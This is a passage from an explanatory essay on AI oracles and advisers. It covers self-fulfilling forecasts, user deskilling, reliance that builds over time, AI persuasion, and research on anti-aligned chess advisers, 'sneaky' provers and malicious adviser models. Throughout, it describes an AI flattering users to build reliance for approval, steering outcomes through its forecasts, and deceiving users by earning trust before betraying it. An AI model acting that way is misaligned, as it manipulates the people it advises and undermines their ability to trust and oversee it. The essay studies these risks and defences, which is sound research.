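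Training is also slow. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns only from that one, and a six-year forecast takes six years to score. Some questions also require people to act without advice. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors also test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. To train an oracle on the minister's question, a government would sometimes have to adopt a payroll tax cut without seeing the forecast.

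Users also have to go without an answer once it is hidden. If they ask a second oracle the same question, hiding the first one's answer no longer creates a world without forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein consider two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast the price of computer chips. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer but people do read the other's. The two answers are consistent only at a fixed point, so the problem comes back. In the example of the fictional company, if people were going to read one oracle's prediction of 6, the other would predict 7.8. The first would then predict 8.88, and the predictions would climb towards 10.5. By late 2026 many companies run general models that people ask about the same events, so this looks like the normal case.

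### Reporting a range that the oracle cannot choose

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger is in letting an oracle choose between fixed points, which are predictions that stay accurate after they are announced. He doesn't see the oracle's influence itself as the problem, because people consult an oracle wanting its answer to influence them. He proposes to remove the oracle's choice by having it report a set of probabilities under a rule fixed in advance.

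Someone told that the chance of a run is between 10% and 30% might settle on "about 15%" and act on that. Heitzig wants the answer to remain correct whichever part of it people settle on. Let C be the reported set and f(C) the chance of the event after people hear it. The condition is

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The right-hand side collects the results of every narrower reading C′ of the answer, including the empty set, which stands for refusing to answer. When the two sides are equal, C contains exactly the results that some reading would bring about. Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle has to report the smallest, called the least fixed point. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, because enlarging C can only add readings.

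The calculation is easiest if the oracle must report an unbroken range. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% when the paper publishes nothing, and that announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single number within it. The oracle starts from 30% and calculates that announcing 30% would lead to 24.6%, so it widens the range to include 24.6%. Announcing 24.6% would lead to 19.5%, so it widens the range again. The lower end keeps moving towards 10% and never passes it. The final answer is 10% to 30%, where 30% is the chance without a forecast and 10% is the chance that repeated honest forecasts would approach. If forecasts have no effect on the event, the answer is the ordinary single probability.

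This answer leaves out 90%, although announcing 90% would make it true. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from 30% and keeps correcting the forecast will never reach 90%. But if the chance without a forecast were 65%, the same rule would give 65% to 90%. A small difference in the starting estimate near the tipping point can therefore completely change the answer. He also offers a version that includes every fixed point, but for this bank its range would run from at least 10% to 90%, too wide to help a depositor much.

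The rule also needs an estimate of how people would react to many announcements that nobody will make. Only the estimate for the announcement the oracle does make can be checked against what happens, and Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to the others as an open question. If those estimates were skewed, the oracle could shift the range while still following the rule. So far the proposal consists of proofs and calculated examples, and nobody has trained an oracle to use it. It seems most promising as one of the written criteria in the Scientist AI design, which is where Heitzig places it.

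### From one treatment to many linked decisions

The survival model influences one decision, about radiotherapy, at the hospitals that use it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that some researchers use a separate term for cases like this, where a decision affects the outcomes of particular people rather than a whole population. A general oracle could affect both, for example if employers, banks and ministries all consulted it about the same economy.

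Suppose each extra point of youth unemployment in a public forecast makes employers cautious enough to add 0.3 points to the actual rate. If a recession abroad would add one point by itself, the accurate forecast is a rise of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 points. If banks also respond to the forecast by lending less and shops by ordering less, each adding another 0.3 points per forecast point, the accurate forecast becomes a rise of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. If a fourth group reacted as strongly, each point in the forecast would add 1.2 points to the actual rate, and several forecasts might prove accurate, as with the bank. The numbers are invented and real reactions wouldn't simply add up, but the example shows how reactions that are harmless individually could together let an oracle choose which outcome to bring about. The reactions would also grow if people followed the oracle more often.

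Hudson and Treutlein argue that the forecasts that come true should tend to look good to the people who hear them, because if a forecast implies they will do something they'd regret, they can refuse. This works best when one person controls the outcome. A bank run depends on many people, so a depositor who hears that one is likely may be wise to withdraw her money at once, even though every depositor would be better off if they all stayed calm.

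An oracle that aims for the best total score across questions can also gain by giving answers that make later questions easier. If its forecast persuades the minister to drop an unusual training scheme, for example, next year's youth unemployment becomes easier to predict. Hudson and Treutlein think it is safer for an oracle to treat each question separately, and that ordinary training may make it do so by default. But they say current methods can neither guarantee this nor test for it.

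Hospitals can find out whether a survival model does harm by comparing their results with those of hospitals that don't use it. If every employer, bank and ministry consulted the same question-answering AI, there would be no such group to compare with. A government could withhold the forecasts from some regions, but people there would hear about them from people elsewhere.

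## Does being free to ignore advice keep people in control?

An oracle can't cut a tax or close a training scheme. The minister has to do it, and she can always say no. Much of the case for preferring oracles to agents rests on this, and it is a good argument for a single question. But a minister who finds the oracle useful may ask it hundreds of questions over several years. She can sensibly refuse its advice in the fifth year only if she has her own view of what to do instead and is in the habit of acting on her own judgment.

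Oberman (2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later, she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone. Her goals never changed, and she was free to ignore every instruction.

### Doctors working without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use a program that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and in many randomised trials it has helped doctors find more adenomas. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who use such a program perform without it. Four Polish clinics had introduced one in late 2021 and then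 switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers looked at colonoscopies done without the program, and compared those from the three months or so before its introduction with those from the three months after. Nineteen doctors performed these 1,443 procedures, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the program arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With the program on, the rate was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance.

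This doesn't show that the program caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 795 of the study's colonoscopies before introducing the program and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. The patients' median age also dropped from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas more than twice as often in people aged 60 or over. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for anything they hadn't recorded.

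The study lacks important data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. If busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. Venet Osmani also raises the heavier workload in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), and questions whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. The clinics with the highest initial detection rates also saw the largest falls, which could happen if those clinics had been lucky in the months beforehand.

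A later Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
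|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval seems to rule out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths. The results for the less experienced doctors are weaker evidence because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A Japanese team also found no loss of skill, but its *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) describes the studies so far as too varied for a definite conclusion.

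Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the AI. A minister who kept consulting an oracle would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

A reliable tool can also be worth some loss of skill. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, much as people did when they got calculators. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply to this and other criticism, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

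### Skipping the practice

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about cause, though so far mostly on simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment added a test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions. The table shows the results for the final three problems.

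| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with earlier test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from GPT-5, so that group kept more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they used the earlier test to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance.

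How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the less motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for answers, although the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

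These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for getting a problem right, so skipping one didn't reduce their pay. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so they can't say how long the effect lasts. A school trial by Bastani and colleagues suggests that it can outlast a single session. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who had it did 48% better during practice than those who didn't, but 17% worse in an exam without it.

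The students mostly failed to learn a skill, whereas an expert might forget one. Failing to learn may be the larger risk for the ministry. Its senior economists learned to forecast before the oracle arrived, but a new recruit who always starts from the oracle's forecast may never learn to make one. When the senior economists retire, the ministry will still be free to reject the oracle's advice, but it will be less able to produce its own forecasts.

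### How reliance could build up

Oberman's model is about habit and leaves skill out. It follows a person's reliance, e, which is the share of her decisions that follow the advice. In each round she follows the oracle's message with probability e and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes to

e′ = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

where h is how much reliance a message builds and d is how much fades each round. Each message works only on the part of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises.

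Suppose h is 0.10, d is 0.05 and her reliance starts at zero. After one round it is 0.10. In the next, 5% of that fades, leaving 0.095, and the message adds a tenth of the remaining 0.90, bringing it to 0.185. Her reliance reaches 0.37 after five rounds and about 0.54 after ten. It settles at h/(h + d), or 0.67, where each round's growth equals its decay. If the oracle then stopped building reliance, her reliance would take about 14 rounds to fall by half.

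Oberman measures the person's control by the payoff she can guarantee whatever the oracle tells her. In his smallest example, she can do a hard task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0, and without advice she always does the hard one. At a reliance of 0.67, she can guarantee only 0.33 per round, because a hostile oracle could send her to the easy task 67% of the time. A helpful oracle would recommend the hard task and she would lose nothing, but she would depend on it continuing to do so.

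### When building reliance pays

An oracle rewarded for people's approval may have a reason to make them rely on it more. In Oberman's model, the oracle chooses in each round between the most helpful answer and a more flattering or engaging message that builds reliance but earns slightly less approval. He assumes that people who rely on an oracle second-guess it less and so rate the same answer higher. Building reliance therefore lowers approval slightly now but raises it later.

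In his numerical example, the flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, and reliance does not fade. Each 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, but the oracle values approval in each round at 95% of approval in the round before. If the oracle flatters in the first round of a 15-round session, the extra approval over the 14 later rounds is worth 0.097, less than the 0.1 it lost. In a 16-round session, there are 15 later rounds and the extra approval is worth 0.102, so flattery gives the oracle a net gain.

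The switch is sharp, but it hardly matters at 16 rounds, because the oracle gains from only one flattering message and reliance stops at 1%. In a session of 100 rounds, the oracle gains from flattery for the first 54, which raises reliance to about 42%. If the relationship has no end, reliance stops at about 47%, or at about 90% if the oracle values each round at 99% of the one before. A developer who tested this oracle only in 15-round conversations would see it give the most helpful answer every time.

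The result depends on the reward, because the oracle would never gain by building reliance if reliance brought no extra approval. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy lacks this incentive, though it may gain from self-fulfilling predictions. Reliance can also grow when the adviser has no incentive to build it, as it did for the driver whose directions were usually right.

### What caps and resets fix

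The simplest safeguard is to check, before release, that people barely rely on the oracle and that no single message can change their behaviour much. Oberman proves that in his model this check gives no lasting protection. Every message passes because its effect is limited by how much the person currently relies on the oracle, but that reliance keeps growing.

A cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on. It doesn't stop the oracle from building reliance up to the cap, and it can't undo harm already done. Suppose the cap is 10%, the oracle recommends the same irreversible mistake in every round, and the person would never make it on her own. After 20 rounds there is an 88% chance that she has made it.

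After a fixed number of rounds, a reset wipes the oracle's memory and returns the person to her original level of reliance. If the sessions are short enough, 15 rounds or fewer in the example, the oracle no longer gains by building reliance. But a reset doesn't help much if the person trusts the oracle from the start, or if the oracle can win her trust within one session. It also can't undo past harm. Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad and a reset erases useful memory.

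It isn't obvious how anyone would carry them out. If developers delete an oracle's memory of the minister, she will still have the habit of agreeing with the oracle. A ministry could approximate a cap by reserving some decisions for staff who haven't consulted the oracle. Oberman points out that the people who enforce a cap may also be users, so their reliance on the oracle could weaken the cap.

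### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the person's unaided ability is fixed. If she also loses skill, as the students may have done, she is worse off even in the rounds when she ignores the advice, and neither a cap nor a reset restores that skill. The model also assumes that her aims stay the same, although years of advice might change them as well as her choices.

Other omissions probably make the model too pessimistic. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. In the model, she can only obey or do what she would have done anyway, and her reliance doesn't fall when the advice turns out badly. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises evidence that real people are more discerning. In one experiment, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. But in another,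 few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

Oberman's paper uses proofs and calculated examples to show that being free to refuse each piece of advice doesn't guarantee control over a long relationship. How fast people would lose control in practice depends on h and d, which the paper doesn't estimate from real users.

### An adviser that can argue

If a club player doubts a knight sacrifice that Stockfish recommends, the engine can only show her more moves and a numerical evaluation. A general question-answering AI could also tell her that she is being timid, find her a study about players who trust their instincts, and answer each of her objections. She would still be free to refuse its advice, but she may have to resist its arguments to do so.

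In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much such arguments can change people's opinions. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a given position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. An average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

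Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

The same instruction made the models less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, mostly with another AI whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and found 81% accurate overall. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions stressed information. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, so they gave a person six or seven inaccurate claims in a few minutes.

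The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. If so, an oracle that made no false claims might be just as persuasive, and the minister's staff could check every fact in its case for the tax cut without noticing which facts it had left out.

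These people were paid to take part, and they gave up nothing by agreeing with a political statement. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. AI also beat expert human persuaders who had researched their topics, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI, but only when it was limited to human writing speed and message length.

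Given that result, the minister could take the modest precaution of asking for a short written recommendation instead of discussing the plan with the oracle. That would make it easier for her to say no. But her staff would lose the chance to question the oracle, and in the experiments with human judges, people who overruled a wrong AI had often caught the mistake by questioning it. As a compromise, some of the staff could question the oracle while others, who see only its written answer and the objections, advise her on whether to follow it.

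## What can be learned from chess advisers that try to make you lose?

Asking for a short written answer would protect the minister from an oracle's arguments, but not from an answer chosen to make her fail. Ordinary chess engines don't give advice meant to make a player lose, but in 2020 Miller and colleagues proposed training some that would.

### Four players and one unknown

The proposal involves four AI players. An advisee plays chess against an opponent of about equal strength. Before the game, a random draw gives the advisee either a friendly adviser, which aims to make it win, or an anti-aligned one, which aims to make it lose. Both advisers have far more computing power than the two players. The advisee knows the odds of the draw but not the result. Before each move, the adviser sends it a message. Depending on the version of the game, the message could contain one suggested move,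 several, or suggestions with reasons.

All four have to be programs at first, because training takes millions of games. People could replace the advisee later. The opponent trains separately and never learns about the advisers. Miller and colleagues want this because people will probably first ask a real oracle about the natural world, which doesn't plan around the advice they get. This assumption fits a question about a cancer drug better than one about payroll taxes.

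The advisee does best to ignore its adviser when the chance that the adviser is friendly falls below some threshold, and that threshold is the main thing to measure. To see whether the advisee is listening, the experimenters could make it choose a move before the message arrives, then let it only keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggested.

A short calculation shows what the threshold depends on. Let q be the chance that the adviser is friendly, g what the advisee gains by listening to a friendly adviser, and l what it loses by listening to an anti-aligned one. Listening pays if qg is greater than (1 − q)l, which means

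q > l/(g + l)

Suppose the advisee scores 0.5 on average without help, 0.9 if it follows a friendly adviser and 0.1 if it follows an anti-aligned one. The gain g and the loss l are both 0.4, so the threshold is 50%. If the advisee learns to reject enough bad suggestions to halve the loss, without rejecting any good ones, the threshold drops to 33%. This is why Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 20% better news about oracles than one of 40%.

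### When a probable liar is worth following

A low threshold can also mean that the advisee has little to lose. Miller and colleagues give the example of a game with N doors, one of which hides a prize. The adviser knows which door it is, and the advisee may open only one. By guessing, the advisee finds the prize 1/N of the time. By following the advice, it finds the prize whenever the adviser is friendly, so following the advice is better than guessing if the adviser's chance of being friendly is above 1/N. With ten doors and an adviser that is friendly in one game out of five, following the advice raises the chance of finding the prize from 10% to 20%. An anti-aligned adviser can only take away the 10% chance that the advisee would have had by guessing.

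A nearly lost chess position is similar. If the advisee expects to score 0.05 and a friendly adviser could raise that to 0.45, the threshold is 11%, even for an advisee that can't judge moves at all. We can learn little from such positions about how to handle a liar. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the advisee's own estimate of its chances, to see whether it listens only when it is desperate. They also suggest a version of Go in which the advisee tries to score as many points as possible, because then it almost always has more to lose.

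If a bad tax plan would do five times as much harm as a good one would do good, the minister would have to be at least 83% sure that the oracle was friendly before following its advice without checking it.

### How an adviser could prove that it is friendly

An anti-aligned adviser can say anything a friendly one can, so a friendly adviser can't earn trust by saying it is friendly. It has to do something an anti-aligned adviser would not want to copy.

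Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only their own. In a separating equilibrium, the two types of adviser behave differently, so the advisee can work out which one it has. In a pooling equilibrium, they behave alike, so the advisee can't tell. A friendly adviser wants the two types to separate, while an anti-aligned one wants to pool or, better still, to convince the advisee that it has proved itself friendly.

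Miller and colleagues show how this works with another door game. One of 12 doors hides a prize of 100, another hides a prize of 10, and the rest hide nothing. The advisee has to open two doors, one after the other, and the adviser names a door before each choice.

A friendly adviser names the door worth 100 and then the door worth 10, for a total of 110. An anti-aligned adviser could also name the 100 to win trust, but the most harm it could then do is withhold the 10. It does better by naming an empty door first. The advisee then knows the adviser is anti-aligned and guesses among the other 11 doors, which are worth 10 on average. If the first tip leads to the 100, the advisee can therefore safely trust the next one, because an anti-aligned adviser would never have revealed the 100.

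Now suppose one of the empty doors hides a trap worth −1,000 that goes off only if the advisee opens that door second. The table shows the advisee's average total under each of the anti-aligned adviser's plans.

| Anti-aligned adviser's plan | Without the trap | With the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Name an empty door, after which the advisee ignores it | 10 | −81 |
| Name the 100, then the worst door left | 100 | −900 |

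With the trap in place, the anti-aligned adviser is willing to give away the 100, so finding it is no longer evidence that the adviser is friendly. If the advisee thought there was a 50% chance that the adviser was friendly, it should still think so. The advisee also has to open another door, and if it guessed among the remaining 11, it would lose 90 on average. By the formula above, following the second tip beats guessing only if the adviser is more than 90% likely to be friendly.

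Miller and colleagues conclude that the advisee can't tell the two types of adviser apart in this game, because an anti-aligned adviser would copy whatever earned trust. This assumes that the trap looks like an empty room when the advisee opens its door first. If the advisee could recognise the trap, a friendly adviser could send the advisee there in the first round, when the trap is harmless, and then to the 100. An anti-aligned adviser wouldn't copy this, since it would use up the trap. An adviser may therefore be able to show that it is friendly by giving up its best means of doing harm.

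A hundred good answers to the minister's small budget questions are like the prize of 100. They would be strong evidence of friendliness if no later answer could do much more harm than they did good, but a six-year tax plan might do that much harm.

An anti-aligned adviser, which tries to make the player lose, may suggest strong moves to win trust, but these may leave the player in a position they can win without help. If it suggests a bad move too early, the player may see through it and stop listening. It has to find moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later, which requires knowing how the player sees the board. A friendly adviser needs some of the same knowledge, because the best move may look so strange that the player takes it for sabotage.

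### What researchers have trained since

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have trained the four players, though several experiments cover parts of the idea. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI came closest in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, which used school mathematics. They trained one model to play two roles, assigned at random. It was rewarded most in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier was meanwhile trained to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and became harder to fool.

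People with limited time then judged the solutions. As the models' training went on, people became more accurate on the helpful solutions and less accurate on the sneaky ones. So a model that had learned to fool a small program could also fool people, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build Miller and colleagues' advisers. But people judged each solution separately, so the sneaky model couldn't build up trust and exploit it later.

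The advisee benefits from training with advisers that try to deceive it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) reports that verifiers trained only with cooperative partners were easy to deceive. Training the helpful adviser to be checkable can make it less accurate, though. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, while one trained only to be correct solved about 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided nearly all of this loss by having a second model rewrite finished solutions in a checkable form. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

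Chess engines can also learn to exploit weak players. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), each side had a strong engine and a weaker program that imitated human play. An engine built only to trick the other side's weak partner scored 62.5%, and one built only to help its own weak partner scored 57.0%. The researchers suspect that tricking is easier because it doesn't require looking as far ahead.

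In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the threshold. They gave six recent models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites with viruses, choosing the best of four online listings when one was a scam, and choosing a code change that fixed a security hole. They instructed an adviser model that had the right answer to either help or mislead the six models. Helpful advice raised the success rate by 20 points on average, and malicious advice cut it by 41.

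The models could often identify bad advice. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), they gave helpful advice an average of 0.54 and malicious advice an average of −0.47. They seem to have followed bad suggestions because they didn't evaluate them first.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. In the second, one copy of the model chose an action without seeing the advice, another rated the suggested action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a formula combined the results. The table shows average changes in success, in points, compared with having no adviser. The last column applies the threshold formula to these changes.

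| Remedy | Helpful adviser | Malicious adviser | Chance of helpfulness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20 | −41 | 67% |
| Warning | +4 | −23 | 84% |
| Separate rating | +3 | −4 | 61% |

The warning reduced the harm from bad advice but also removed most of the benefit of good advice, so a warned model needs to be surer of its adviser for listening to be worthwhile. Separate rating removed most of the effect of both good and bad advice. These thresholds are rough because there were only 24 tasks, and the small changes in the last row could easily be noise.

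Suspicion did similar harm in chess. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four copies of a language model discuss each move and vote on it. In a typical game without a liar, the team finished about two pawns ahead of a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200. With a liar whose tactics the researchers had refined over many rounds, the team finished nearly three pawns behind. A weak but honest member did much less damage. Warning the team about a possible liar helped when there was one, but without a liar, the members accused one another, and sometimes themselves, and the team lost most of its lead.

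Training the four players might not produce a fixed threshold. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analysed an adviser that learns from rewards while the advisee always responds as well as it can. When the two players' interests differ, the adviser's behaviour cycles without settling, although its messages stay highly informative. The model builds on a theory of partly conflicting interests, so this result may not hold for an adviser whose only aim is to make the advisee fail.

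### Two games with human liars

In November 2023, members of an online forum tried the idea with people as advisers. Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, describes a game in which Alex, rated very roughly 800 to 900, played a chess program with advice from three people rated roughly 1500 to 1600. Zane advised honestly and the other two lied, and each adviser knew only their own role. The program was officially rated 1600, but Zane guessed that it really played at 1200 to 1300. At that strength, the Elo formula gives an expected score of about 0.09 for Alex playing alone and about 0.85 for one of the advisers. The game took two and a half of the three hours allowed.

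Alex won. He knew that some of the advice was deceptive, so he avoided risky positions and concentrated on whether each suggested move was good, instead of testing the advisers. He found this much easier than thinking of good moves himself. Yet at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser.

One of the lies helped Alex. At move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Because aphyer also thought it was best, aphyer invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a quieter move. A chess engine later showed that the worry was justified and the aggressive move could have lost the game. Honest advice also failed at times. Near the end, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found the idea suspicious. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back good moves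 that look like tricks.

The players had doubts about the result. Zane had wanted a larger gap in skill and more time, and pointed out that the liars had spent the first half of the game giving good advice to win trust. Aphyer had planned to betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended first. Aphyer thought the plan would quite likely have worked with 15 more moves. Alex doubted that his method would work against much stronger advisers. Zane still considered the win a hopeful sign.

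Max, the advisee in the other game, was new to chess and lost. He had one honest adviser and two liars, all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, which uses a different scale from Alex's rating. His opponent was a weaker program with an official rating of 1400, and the time limit was again three hours. He misunderstood chess notation at least once and played a move that nobody had suggested. Later, one of the liars told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook at once. He lost his queen on the next move and was soon checkmated.

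Max then said he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but when he found out, he named the other with 90% confidence. He lost even though he had judged his advisers correctly by the end, while Alex misjudged his and still won.

Zane thought that the short time limit and the confusion about notation made the game a poor test. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people who ask an AI for help with a hard problem will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers have to prevent the mistakes this causes. The commenter added that it would also be a finding if honest advisers didn't dare to suggest a pause to explain the notation because the advisee might suspect a trick. Others replied that a beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three honest advisers, and compared the game to giving a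 hard programming task to a grandmother who has never programmed.

The commenter is right that confusion belongs in the test, but Max's loss doesn't show how much damage the liars did, as the critics say. To measure that, Zane, who organised only two games, would have needed similar beginners to play with three honest advisers. Le Mercier and colleagues made this kind of comparison by replacing the liar with a weak but honest player.

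### From one lost game to an oracle

The most useful lesson seems to be to judge the move rather than the adviser, as Alex did. Robinson and colleagues' models also did better against malicious advice when one copy rated the suggested action without reading the arguments for it. That is another reason for the minister's staff to form their own view before they read the oracle's.

But this works only if the advisee can see roughly where a move leads. Alex's advisers were about 700 rating points above him, whereas Stockfish's top setting in Keren's experiments was nearly 1,700 points above a player rated 1500. Max's advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they had to argue from general principles, and the honest adviser found it hard to make a better case than the liars. In *AI debate*, another forum test from that month, a player rated about 1450 questioned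 two advisers about a position, thought there was a 75% chance that the liar was the honest one, and chose the blunder the liar recommended.

These advisers were also amateurs who had been told to lie, which leaves open whether an AI would start deceiving people without being taught to. Aphyer guessed that deception might be one of the last skills where AI overtakes people. That looks less likely now that AI has beaten expert human persuaders, though persuading someone isn't the same as lying without getting caught.

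Bad advice in chess also costs only one game, while following an oracle's bad advice could do irreversible harm. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a way to limit the damage without knowing whether an adviser is friendly. Suppose 25% of patients need a risky treatment, and treating someone who doesn't need it does as much harm as treating someone who does need it does good. Without more information, doctors should treat nobody. They then tell an AI only whether each patient has a certain trait, which 1% of them share. The AI can claim that everyone with the trait needs treatment, but it can't claim that most of the others do, because that would contradict the known 25%. A hostile AI can therefore get at most 1% of patients wrongly treated, and a friendly one can help at most 1%. The minister could let the oracle choose the towns for a small pilot scheme, but set the national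 tax rate without its advice.

Miller and colleagues warn that practice with chess advisers could itself do harm, because developers who have learned to outwit one might wrongly conclude that they can safely handle a general adviser. The practice would not help against an oracle that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests. Training deceptive advisers for other subjects is also dangerous. An anti-aligned adviser in a bridge-building game would produce plans with hidden flaws, and somebody might use those plans for a real bridge.

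One proposal for testing how far a result generalises is to repeat the experiment in many games, including ones with chance, hidden information or more than two players. The experiments would also vary the gap in skill, the length of the messages and the odds of getting a friendly adviser. Some advisers could have aims that only partly conflict with the advisee's, such as getting the opponent's queen captured during the game. If the same way of handling advice worked in almost all these cases, that would be some reason to expect it to work with an oracle. If it worked only under certain conditions, people could plan to use oracles only under those conditions.

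Robinson and colleagues' three tasks are a small version of this test, and the simplest precaution, a warning, fails it. With a malicious adviser, the warning raised success by 28 points on the websites and 25 points in online shopping, but by less than one point in choosing code.

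## Could a general adviser deceive for reasons a narrow one never has?

The liars in the forum chess games lied because someone had asked them to. Nobody would ask the minister's oracle to lie, so it would deceive her only if its training had given it some other reason.

### Mistakes, flattery and strategy

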